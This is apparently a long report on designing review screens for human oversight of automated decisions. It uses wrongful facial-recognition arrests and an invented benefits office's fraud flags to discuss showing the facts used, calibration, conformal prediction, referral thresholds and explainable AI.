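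The Jacksonville Beach police department already had a written policy that treats results from the state's facial recognition system as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to make their own identification. Dillon complains that the policy doesn't specify what evidence would be good enough, so an officer could reasonably think a lineup satisfied it.

A federal court in Kentucky recently strengthened the general rule. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge refused to dismiss his suit and found that the detective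 was not immune from it at this stage, but has not decided whether the detective is liable.

A ban on uncorroborated matches might not have protected Dillon, because the police could point to the lineup as corroboration. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Detroit and Indiana address this by forbidding arrests based only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo lineup. At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Vermont, have banned police from using the technology, and Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it.

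To be useful, corroboration of a face match has to come from something other than the person's appearance. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, although bank records placed her in Tennessee. Those records could contradict the match because they did not depend on what she looked like. Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss her lawsuit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

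### What the operator needs for each case

The same gaps can appear on a caseworker's screen. Before accepting or rejecting an output, the operator needs six kinds of information.

- The facts that the system used, with the source and date of each. A caseworker can check an income figure against the employer's records only after learning that it came from the employer, and for which month.
- Values that are missing, estimated or in conflict. In Allegheny County, "no record found" would have told call screeners something quite different from the zeros that the faulty queries returned.
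- Relevant facts that the system did not have. No screen can list everything unknown, but it can name the usual gaps, such as payslips and phone calls, and link to whatever is on file.
- Whether the case falls within the system's intended use. A model built for employees may produce a perfectly normal-looking score for somebody who is self-employed.
- What will happen if the operator accepts the output, and how hard it is to undo. Dillon needed almost a year to get the arrest expunged from his record, and his mugshot stayed on public websites after prosecutors dropped the case.
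- The result of any earlier review, including who carried it out, which the principal at Kenwood missed.

Gaps in the system's information are especially easy to overlook, because a neat list of facts looks complete. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for treating human review as a reason to exempt AI tools from stricter rules. Froude argues that the system has already selected which information to use and which to ignore by the time a reviewer sees its output. The reviewer also cannot unsee the result, so it influences what they do next even if they believe they are judging independently.

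A screen should give reviewers easy access to the evidence that the system lacked or misread. Froude is right that a screen cannot restore a reviewer's independence, but the call screeners in Allegheny County showed that reviewers can still make useful checks when the system has influenced them.

### Two screens for the same claim

Suppose a woman claiming from the invented benefits office earns £1,100 a month, paid on the first. November 1 is a Sunday, so her employer pays her November wages on Friday, October 30, and she receives two months' wages in October. She reports October earnings of £1,100, but her employer's payroll feed shows £2,200, so the system flags the claim. Under the office's rules, wages count towards the month in which they were due, so her claim is correct.

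The office could show the flag in either of these ways:

| Information | Score-only screen | Screen that allows a check |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Flagged, risk score 81 | Flagged, risk score 81 |
| Facts used | Not shown | October earnings on claim form: £1,100 (October 29). October earnings in payroll feed: £2,200 (November 2). Rent: £650 (tenancy agreement, March 3) |
| Missing, estimated or conflicting values | Not shown | The two earnings figures conflict. Childcare costs are an estimate from last year's claim |
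| Facts the system did not have | Not shown | Pay dates and payslips. Two payslips are on file, with a link to each |
| Intended use | Not shown | Within intended use: employee with one employer |
| Earlier review | Not shown | None |
| Effect of upholding the flag | Not shown | The £420 payment due on November 6 stops. Releasing it later takes five working days |

When the screen shows only a score, the caseworker can uphold the flag, clear it, or leave the screen to look for records without knowing which ones matter. The score might help the caseworker decide which claim to open first, but it gives them nothing to verify.

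With the other screen, the caseworker can see that the earnings figures conflict and that one is exactly double the other. The payslips show payments on October 1 and October 30, the second for November. The caseworker applies the rule about due dates, clears the flag and records the reason. If the payslips were missing, the caseworker could get the same information by calling the employer.

The caseworker could use the same steps to confirm a correct flag. If the second payslip showed £1,100 of overtime worked in October, that would mean the woman had left it off her claim, and the caseworker would uphold the flag. The caseworker also knows that upholding the flag will stop a £420 payment, which is a good reason to look at the payslips first.

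The second screen would work almost as well without the score. DWP's reviewers of advance requests already work without one. What a score can usefully add and whether the system should give reasons for its flag are separate questions. The screen above shows that two figures conflict, which the caseworker can confirm, but not whether the conflict caused the flag.

### What reviewers asked for

The second screen doesn't require a caseworker to open the payslips. How people use a screen depends partly on what they think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues found this in workshops on AI grading, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The 12 participants, who worked in four groups of three, all had grading experience and ranged from undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. Half came from computer science and half from psychology.

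In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They had the answers, the marks and a sample solution on paper. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant blamed the layout, saying it looked so much like ordinary grading that they fell back on old habits.

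When they discussed better approaches, participants wanted to concentrate on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who might fail because of an error. They asked for four things:

- a clear account of their role and responsibilities
- insight into how the system reached its marks and where it was weak
- a way to make a worthwhile contribution
- contact with other people doing the job, and in some groups with the AI itself

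In the second session, each group drew its ideal screen on paper. All four designs included ways to sort or group the answers. Other ideas included progress bars, highlighted passages, measures of the system's confidence, and reminders to take a break. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative answers, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas and colleagues caution that a humanlike AI colleague could make the job more pleasant but also encourage people to rely on it too much.

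Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider. The points cover variety and meaning in the work, understanding the system and one's role, getting feedback, and freedom over timing and method. They also cover relationships with colleagues, the people affected, and the AI, as well as avoiding overload and conflicting responsibilities. The researchers offer the points as prompts for reflection because improving one can make another worse.

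Two groups left the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests out of their designs and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade everything. This makes sense for someone monitoring a large batch of outputs, but it would be dangerous in a benefits office where flags stop payments, because a claimant could lose money over a flag that no caseworker had read. There, the screen should require a decision on each flag.

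The workshops are good evidence of what reviewers may want, but the participants were few and young, and had little or no experience of grading with AI. The researchers did not test whether the paper designs helped anyone catch more errors, and people could enjoy using a screen and still miss mistakes.

### The cost of showing too much

Putting every available fact on the screen can give caseworkers too much to read. Rotterdam's fraud model used 315 inputs for each person. If a caseworker in the invented office spent five seconds reading each of that many inputs, one claim would take about 26 minutes and the month's 190 flagged claims would take 83 hours, not including time spent reading payslips.

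Extra information can also change what operators think they are supposed to do. Faas and colleagues give the example of a counter showing how many tests a reviewer has not rechecked, which could overwhelm reviewers or convince them that they should recheck everything. They suggest this as a risk for designers to consider and did not measure it.

The first screen should show the facts a caseworker can act on: conflicts, gaps, out-of-date values, and figures that an outside record could confirm. The rest can go behind a link. This selection can hide a fact that matters, so the office can test it on past flags that turned out to be wrong, by asking which fact exposed each mistake and whether the proposed screen would have shown it.

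If "within intended use" appears in large type on nearly every claim, caseworkers will probably stop reading it and miss the rare claim that falls outside intended use. The screen can show the normal result in a small line and use a prominent warning for exceptions. The small line should still appear on routine claims, because a blank space could mean either that the claim passed or that the check never ran.

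### A one-page statement of limits

Information that is the same for every claim can go on a separate page that caseworkers read in training and can open from any case. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight is a useful starting point for this page. It covers a system's functions, its inputs and outputs, how independently it acts, and the conditions in which it may perform badly.

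Operators also need to know what to do in those conditions. According to Dillon, the training materials for Florida's facial recognition database warn that poor images make results less reliable, but set no numerical standard for image quality and leave the user to decide whether there is a match. An officer could accept that warning and still not know whether a particular image was good enough.

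For the benefits office, one page could contain the following:

| Entry | What the page would tell caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The system selects claims for a caseworker to check. A flag is not evidence of dishonesty, and nobody may use it to set a penalty |
| Data | It uses the claim form, payroll feed and tenancy records. It cannot read payslips or messages, and the payroll feed may be a week old |
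| Test results | About 14 of every 100 flags are right. The system misses about 20 of every 100 irregular claims |
| Two paydays in one month | Check the pay dates before upholding the flag |
| Income of zero in the payroll feed | Confirm it with the employer, and report it if several claims show the same thing |
| Self-employed claimants | Nobody has tested the system on these claims. Disregard the score and review the claim by hand |
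| Contact and version | The name of the analyst who collects reports of problems, the system's version, and the date of the last test |

The provider can't write this page alone. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis, they found that detailed answers required people who knew the work, the technology and the rules. The provider may know that nobody tested the benefits model on self-employed people, but a caseworker is more likely to know that some employers pay early when payday falls on a Sunday. The analyst should review the page after every update to the model or the payroll feed, since an update could make any line of it wrong.

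## Showing how sure the system is

The woman whose November wages arrived early had a risk score of 81. A caseworker could easily read that as an 81% chance that her claim is irregular, just as the investigator in Jacksonville Beach could read "93%" as the chance of having the right man. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before choosing how to present them. Suppose the benefits office checks and finds that only about 35 in 100 claims with scores in the eighties are irregular. The office then has at least five ways to tell caseworkers how far to trust the system.

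| Display | What the caseworker would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "35% likely to be irregular" | People disagree about what the percentage refers to |
| Plain frequency | "Of 100 claims scored like this, 35 were irregular" | It depends on which past claims count as similar |
| Band | "Medium risk" | People disagree about what "medium" means |
| Short list of answers | "Two paydays in one month, or unreported overtime" | It does not show which answer is likelier |
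| Referral | "No recommendation. Please review this claim" | Errors made with high confidence never reach a person |

Percentages are the most familiar way to show how sure a system is, but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. Most still preferred percentages to words like "high", because numbers seemed more exact.

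A plain frequency avoids some of this confusion because it makes clear what is being counted. That is a good reason to use one, but Warren and colleagues did not test plain frequencies in the experiment that followed their interviews.

### Checking the numbers against what happened

To check whether a percentage or frequency is well calibrated, staff collect past cases whose outcomes they know, group them by stated confidence, and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a weather service that puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days. The forecasts look about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but not if it rains on only 20.

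Here is the same check for the benefits office's 1,140 monthly flags, assuming the system flags every claim that scores 50 or more.

| Risk score | Flagged claims | Irregular claims expected if scores were percentages | Claims that were irregular | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 500 | 275 | 25 | 5% |
| 60–69 | 300 | 195 | 30 | 10% |
| 70–79 | 180 | 135 | 30 | 17% |
| 80–89 | 100 | 85 | 35 | 35% |
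| 90–100 | 60 | 57 | 40 | 67% |
| All flags | 1,140 | 747 | 160 | 14% |

The scores rank the claims sensibly, since a claim in the top group is 13 times as likely to be irregular as one in the bottom group. But they are badly wrong when read as percentages. The expected calibration error, a common measure of this problem, is the average gap between stated and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 51 percentage points.

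The office can fix this without retraining the model by showing the observed frequency in place of the score. A caseworker who knows only that the system flagged a claim should think "of 100 claims like this, 14 were irregular". If the caseworker also knows that the claim scored 81, the number is 35.

Small groups make the check less reliable. With only 60 claims in the top group, the long-run frequency could plausibly be between about 54% and 77%. The outcomes also have to come from real investigation. If the office counts a claim as irregular whenever a caseworker upholds the flag, and caseworkers tend to uphold high scores, the scores will look well calibrated only because caseworkers believed them.

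### Right overall, wrong for a group

Suppose 70 of the 100 claims scored in the eighties come from people with steady wages, and 32 of those are irregular. The other 30 come from app-based workers, and three of those are irregular. The displayed frequency of 35 in 100 is right for the whole group, but the true figure is about 46 in 100 for people with steady wages and 10 in 100 for app-based workers. The display therefore makes an app-based worker's claim look more than three times as likely to be irregular as it is.

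Now suppose app-based work becomes more common, and these workers file 60 of every 100 claims in the group. Even if the share of irregular claims within each type of work stays the same, only about 24 in 100 claims in the group are now irregular, but the screen still shows 35. Overall accuracy might barely change, because this group is a tiny part of the month's 10,000 claims. Whoever monitors the system over time is responsible for detecting this kind of drift.

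The same thing can happen on the first day of use if the past cases come from a different population. Bellotti and Zhao describe a credit-scoring model that was built from the records of mostly older, male card holders and that a lender then applies to applicants who are younger and more often women.

### Making a short list

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed it in the 1990s. The version below needs a trained model and some past cases that were not used to train it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this version in general terms.

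Suppose the benefits office has a second model that suggests why two earnings figures conflict. It divides a total of 1 among four possible causes, giving the largest share to the cause that best fits the data. The office wants lists of causes that contain the true one 90% of the time.

1. The office takes 19 past claims for which it has established the true cause.
2. For each claim, it finds the share that the model gave to the true cause and subtracts it from 1. A share of 0.90 gives a score of 0.10, which means that the model fitted the truth well. A share of 0.22 gives 0.78, a poor fit.
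3. It sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.91.
4. It adds one to the number of past claims, multiplies by the target rate and rounds up if necessary: 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score, 0.78, is the cut-off.
5. For a new claim, it calculates a score for every possible cause as if that cause were true, and lists each one that scores 0.78 or less.

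For the woman with two paydays in October, the last step might look like this:

| Possible cause | Model's share | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paydays in one month | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Unreported overtime | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Unreported second job | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Typing mistake | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

The caseworker now has two possible explanations and can check the payslips to see which is right. The model might give only one explanation for an easier claim and three or four for a harder one, so a longer list also indicates that the model is less certain.

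The 18th score works because the new claim is like the old ones, so its true score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19. It has an 18 in 20 chance of falling in the first 18, and whenever it does, the true cause is on the list. This 90% chance holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce long lists. With fewer than nine past claims, no cut-off guarantees 90%, and the office would have to list every cause.

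The method is much less useful for yes-or-no questions. If the list contains both "irregular" and "sound", the caseworker learns only that the model could not rule out either.

### What the 90% promises

The 90% is an average over many new claims and many possible sets of 19 past claims, not the chance that this woman's list contains the true cause. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers themselves sometimes make this mistake and describe the lists as "personalized". Bellotti and Zhao come close to it when they explain a list of two diseases at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that this patient has one of the two.

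An average can also hide poor performance on some cases. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), one method produced lists of possible answers for a set of tissue images. The lists contained the right answer about 91% of the time overall, but only about 75% of the time for the images on which the model was least reliable, even though the lists for those images were longer.

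Rare outcomes make this worse. In the benefits office, a system that never flagged anything would pass a 90% target while missing every irregular claim. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) therefore sets a separate cut-off for each type of outcome. An office could also set a separate cut-off for each group of claimants, but it would need enough past cases from each group.

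Nineteen past claims are probably too few for the benefits office to set a reliable cut-off. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the usual guarantee assumes a fresh set of past cases before each new use, whereas a hospital would normally set the cut-off once and keep it. In their test on images of colon tissue, with a 90% target, 19% of the cut-offs based on ten past cases gave lists that were right less than 85% of the time. That shortfall disappeared with 200 cases. By the same mathematics, the benefits office has about a one in five chance of falling below 85% with its 19 claims. It should collect a couple of hundred before telling caseworkers that the lists are right nine times in ten.

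The guarantee also fails if the population changes, because new claims are then no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 20 places.

### Do people act on the numbers?

Even a perfectly calibrated number is no use if people don't act on it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 people for a rain task and 175 for a loan task. Each person worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. In the rain task, participants saw a forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay and could change their rating.

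Each participant saw one of five displays, which showed the model's original probabilities, calibrated probabilities, an adjusted version of each, or numbers unrelated to the actual outcomes. Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People's decisions followed the calibrated numbers about as closely as the original ones, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

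The adjusted numbers did affect decisions. The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make choices under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets how strong the distortion is. With the study's value of 0.71, a stated 10% feels like about 17%, and a stated 90% like about 79%. Nizri and colleagues ran this formula roughly in reverse, so that the screen showed a more extreme number that would feel like the calibrated one. In both tasks, decisions followed these numbers more closely than they followed the plain calibrated ones.

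Copying this in an office would be risky. The study measured how closely people followed the system's numbers, but an operator who is there to catch mistakes must sometimes go against them. The adjusted number would also not match how often the outcome occurs, and a caseworker who compared it with past outcomes would have good reason to stop trusting the screen. The null result for plain calibration is limited too, because the original forecasts were off by only nine points on average, which people could easily have failed to notice. A correction from 81% to 35% would be much harder to miss.

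High confidence can even make people resist an output. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were truthful. Some statements described accidents or hospital stays, which the writers might have exaggerated to get more compensation. Participants saw a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI system, which was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% for others. The higher the confidence level shown with an accusation of lying, the further participants' judgments moved away from it.

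This hurt performance when the system was accurate. Performance here is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People may have departed further from extreme verdicts partly because they kept their answers near the middle of the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the departures grew with the system's confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of truthfulness. People may also dislike calling somebody a liar. Caseworkers might be similarly reluctant to uphold flags, although they can check payslips first.

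Confidence displays had very little effect on how accurate people thought chatbot answers were. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 5,151 people each saw one answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw a label, percentage, bubble or phrase showing high or low confidence. High confidence raised the answer's average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. This change seems small given that the percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. When an answer turned out to be wrong, people lost more trust if it had come with high confidence.

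Experts did not rely on confidence scores much either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The agents' help raised teams' accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%. But by the researchers' count, teams relied on confidence scores for only 2.2% of revised answers. They were right 52.3% of the time when they did so, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge.

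The two agents' confidence scores were not directly comparable, because different people had built the agents and nobody had put the scores on a common scale. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. An office that uses systems from two providers could have the same problem. A researcher compiled the counts by watching recordings and noting the reasons players gave, so the counts may miss cases where a score influenced players who didn't mention it.

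Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found only two that tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the stated certainty was high. That is worrying, because operators most need to question an output when it is confident and wrong. In an experiment with 208 participants reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people also felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, and written reasons for the uncertainty made no difference.

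Earlier trials of short lists were more encouraging. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, cite work by Babbar and colleagues in which lists of possible answers improved people's accuracy. Noorani and colleagues propose having the expert write a list first. The system then removes unlikely answers and adds likely ones that the expert missed. One limit is set on how often it may remove the correct answer, and another on how often it may fail to add the correct answer when the expert has missed it. In their tests, the joint lists were shorter, contained the correct answer more often, or both. The expert still has to choose from the list, and Hullman and colleagues note that a standard list includes no guidance on how to do so.

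### The operator's own confidence

Operators also have to combine the system's confidence with their own. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence people had in their first answer reduced their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Keeping a confident first answer is sensible if people's confidence reflects what they know, but harmful if they are confidently wrong.

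Earlier proofs showed that even when a system's confidence is calibrated, a rational expert who always gives more weight to more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds on this work, proving that good decisions are easier to learn from experience when the expert's own confidence is aligned with the system's. In the benefits office, alignment would mean that if both the caseworker and the system think claim A is more likely to be irregular than claim B, then A really is at least as likely to be irregular. Data from two earlier human studies suggest that alignment need not be perfect. The proof assumes that the decision-maker always finds out what happened, which caseworkers often don't.

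On this evidence, the office shouldn't expect a confidence display to make caseworkers reject wrong flags, but it could help them decide where to spend their time. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed used one to judge "how much research I should put in myself".

### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

With referral by threshold, the system answers only when its confidence is above a set level and sends all other cases to a person. The level also determines how much work people get, which is a question for alert design.

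*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test in which the model got 89 of 1,218 questions wrong, or 7.3%. Setting aside the least confident fifth of the answers removed 64 of those errors. The other 25 were among the 975 answers that a reviewer would have accepted unchecked, an error rate of 2.6%. The most confident 35% of answers contained no errors, but a reviewer who accepted only those would have had to check the other 791.

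Those 25 answers show the main weakness of referral, which is that nobody reviews errors made with high confidence. Better calibration can't remove the problem, because even well-calibrated answers at 97% confidence are wrong three times in 100. In the benefits office, the 40 irregular claims that the system doesn't flag are errors of this kind.

Several proposals from 2026 offer more careful ways to choose cases for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) evaluates a review queue by how much wrong information remains after reviewers have used up their time, rather than by how risky the queued answers looked.

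*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* also takes into account what a review costs and how often reviewers are wrong. In a simplified example for the benefits office, suppose a review costs £12, paying an irregular claim loses £420, and caseworkers miss one irregular claim in five. Reviewing an irregular claim then saves 0.8 × £420 = £336 on average, so a review is worth doing when the chance of irregularity is above 12/336, or about 3.6%. Even the lowest-scoring flagged claims, at 5%, are worth reviewing, but reviewing an unflagged claim, at 0.45%, would save only about £1.50 on average. If the office followed this rule strictly, it would never review unflagged claims and so would never find out if their chance of irregularity had risen from 0.45% to 5%. It should therefore review some of them anyway to keep its estimates up to date.

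*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal that deals most directly with confident errors. Its method compares the model's past answers with those of reviewers and uses the differences to correct the model's answers and confidence on similar cases. It recalculates the referral threshold as reviews come in. It also sends people some cases above the threshold, chosen because the answers would be informative. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, the method needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the alternatives.

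Zhang and colleagues assume that cases come from a stable population and that reviewers are always right. The second assumption is doubtful because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. If reviewers copy a confident mistake, the method will count it as confirmed and assign higher confidence to similar cases. An office could reduce this risk by hiding the system's answer and confidence from reviewers of these extra cases, much as DWP does with advance requests.

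## Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

A caseworker looking at a risk score of 81 will probably want to know why the system chose this claim. Developers have built many tools to answer that question, known as explainable AI, and most describe how a model reached its output. But an operator who is there to catch mistakes needs to know whether the output is right.

### Five explanations of one flag

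The woman whose November wages arrived on October 30 declared earnings of £1,100, but the payroll feed showed £2,200. The table below shows how five common kinds of explanation might present the flag on her case. The second row assumes a system that reads scanned forms as images.

| Kind of explanation | How software produces it | What the caseworker might see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on input factors | It changes or withholds facts and measures how far the score moves | "Earnings gap: +54. Estimated childcare costs: +6" |
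| Highlighted image regions | It works out which parts of a picture affect the output most, and colours them | The claim form, with the earnings box in red |
| Similar past cases | It finds the past claims that most resemble this one | "Three claims had payroll earnings at double the declared figure. Two were early paydays, and one was an unreported job" |
| Smallest change | It searches for the smallest edit to the facts that would alter the result | "With payroll earnings of £1,350, the system would not have flagged this claim" |
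| Written reasons | A language model writes a justification | "The claimant declared only half the income her employer reported, which suggests that she left out earnings" |

The weights in the first row could come from SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a claim with typical values for every fact scores 21. Replacing the typical earnings gap with the woman's raises the score to 73, replacing only the childcare estimate raises it to 25, and replacing both raises it to 81. The earnings gap adds 52 points if it is replaced first and 56 if it is replaced second, so its weight is the average, 54. The childcare estimate adds 4 or 8, so its weight is 6. The two weights add up to 60, the difference between her score and the typical one. With more facts, the method averages over every possible order, or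 over a sample of them.

One way to highlight an image works similarly. For one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, software moved a small black square across a picture, ten pixels at a time, and recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed at each position. The places where the score changed most became the hot spots on a heatmap. Grad-CAM, a more common method, calculates the hot spots from activity inside the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, and 20 of those studies used Grad-CAM.

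Weights and heatmaps can describe the model perfectly and still not help the caseworker decide. The earnings gap did cause the woman's flag, but the caseworker needs to know why the gap exists. An explanation based on the smallest change has the same limit. The system has no pay dates, so it can never suggest that the result would differ if the second payment were for November. The similar past cases are more useful here because they suggest an innocent cause that the caseworker can look for in the payslips.

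Written reasons may have little to do with the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents what the original model computes. It points out that explanations added afterwards often come from a second, simpler model, which is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But the sentence in the last row would mislead even if it were faithful, because the woman did declare only half the income her employer reported but hadn't left out any earnings.

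### Two effects behind one average

An explanation can improve people's decisions by helping them accept correct advice more often or reject wrong advice more often. Average accuracy combines both effects, although only the second makes a person useful as a safeguard.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated them in an experiment on used cars. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not dealers. Each person looked at 16 real listings, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. A language model also assessed every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right 75% of the time.

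Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, two more verdicts from the model (one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details), or all three.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
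| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The first two rows compare everyone who saw explanations with everyone who did not, and the last two do the same for the separate verdicts.

Explanations raised average accuracy by about three percentage points because participants agreed more often with a model that was usually right. Participants caught no more of the model's mistakes, and the small fall in overriding could easily be chance. Even the group that saw everything got only 66.9% of listings right, and every group would have done better by accepting all of the model's verdicts.

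The separate verdicts made people significantly worse at catching mistakes. At the rates in the table, showing the verdicts lowers overall accuracy whenever the advice is right less than about 55% of the time. In the benefits office, only 14% of flags are right. If caseworkers changed their behaviour as much as the car buyers did, they would uphold about 8 more of the month's 160 correct flags and about 60 more of the 980 wrong ones. Caseworkers with payslips might well behave differently, but this example shows why a result from a system that is usually right may not apply to one whose flags are usually wrong.

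### When two sources agree

The harm from showing separate verdicts came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. On those listings, showing the verdicts raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had arranged for the model to be right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts matched.

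Agreement between sources can be strong evidence if they are independent. If two independent sources are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, they will be right 90% of the time when they agree. If the second source just repeats the first, the figure stays at 75%. The verdicts on the cars came from the same language model, so they could share its biases about cars and prices, as Mishra and colleagues point out. Two models in the benefits office could both flag the woman's claim because both used the £2,200 figure from the same payroll feed. The photo lineup in Jacksonville Beach had a similar flaw, because the witness and the software were both responding to the same man's appearance.

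Seeing that the verdicts conflicted had almost no effect on how often people overrode wrong advice (46.7%, versus 46.2% when the conflict was hidden). Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and each explanation covered only its own verdict, not why the two differed. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating how often the system is wrong in such cases. That would help only if conflicts predict errors, and this experiment was deliberately designed so that they did not. It also included only eight wrong listings of each type, and participants never learned the right answers, so they could not discover which signals to trust.

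### Fluent reasons and rising confidence

Language models can produce a readable justification for almost any output, and people often find these justifications convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations also improve decisions. The researchers asked 320 people to judge, from a short description, either whether a person earned more than a set income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three-quarters also saw the model's reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

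None of the styles changed people's accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often when they came with neutral reasons than when they came alone. The extremely persuasive reasons had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. This finding deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that asking a language model to write in a sober tone won't solve the problem.

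People can also become surer of their answers without getting better at the task. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing piece of a visual pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and finally after seeing a heatmap or written reasons.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
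|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

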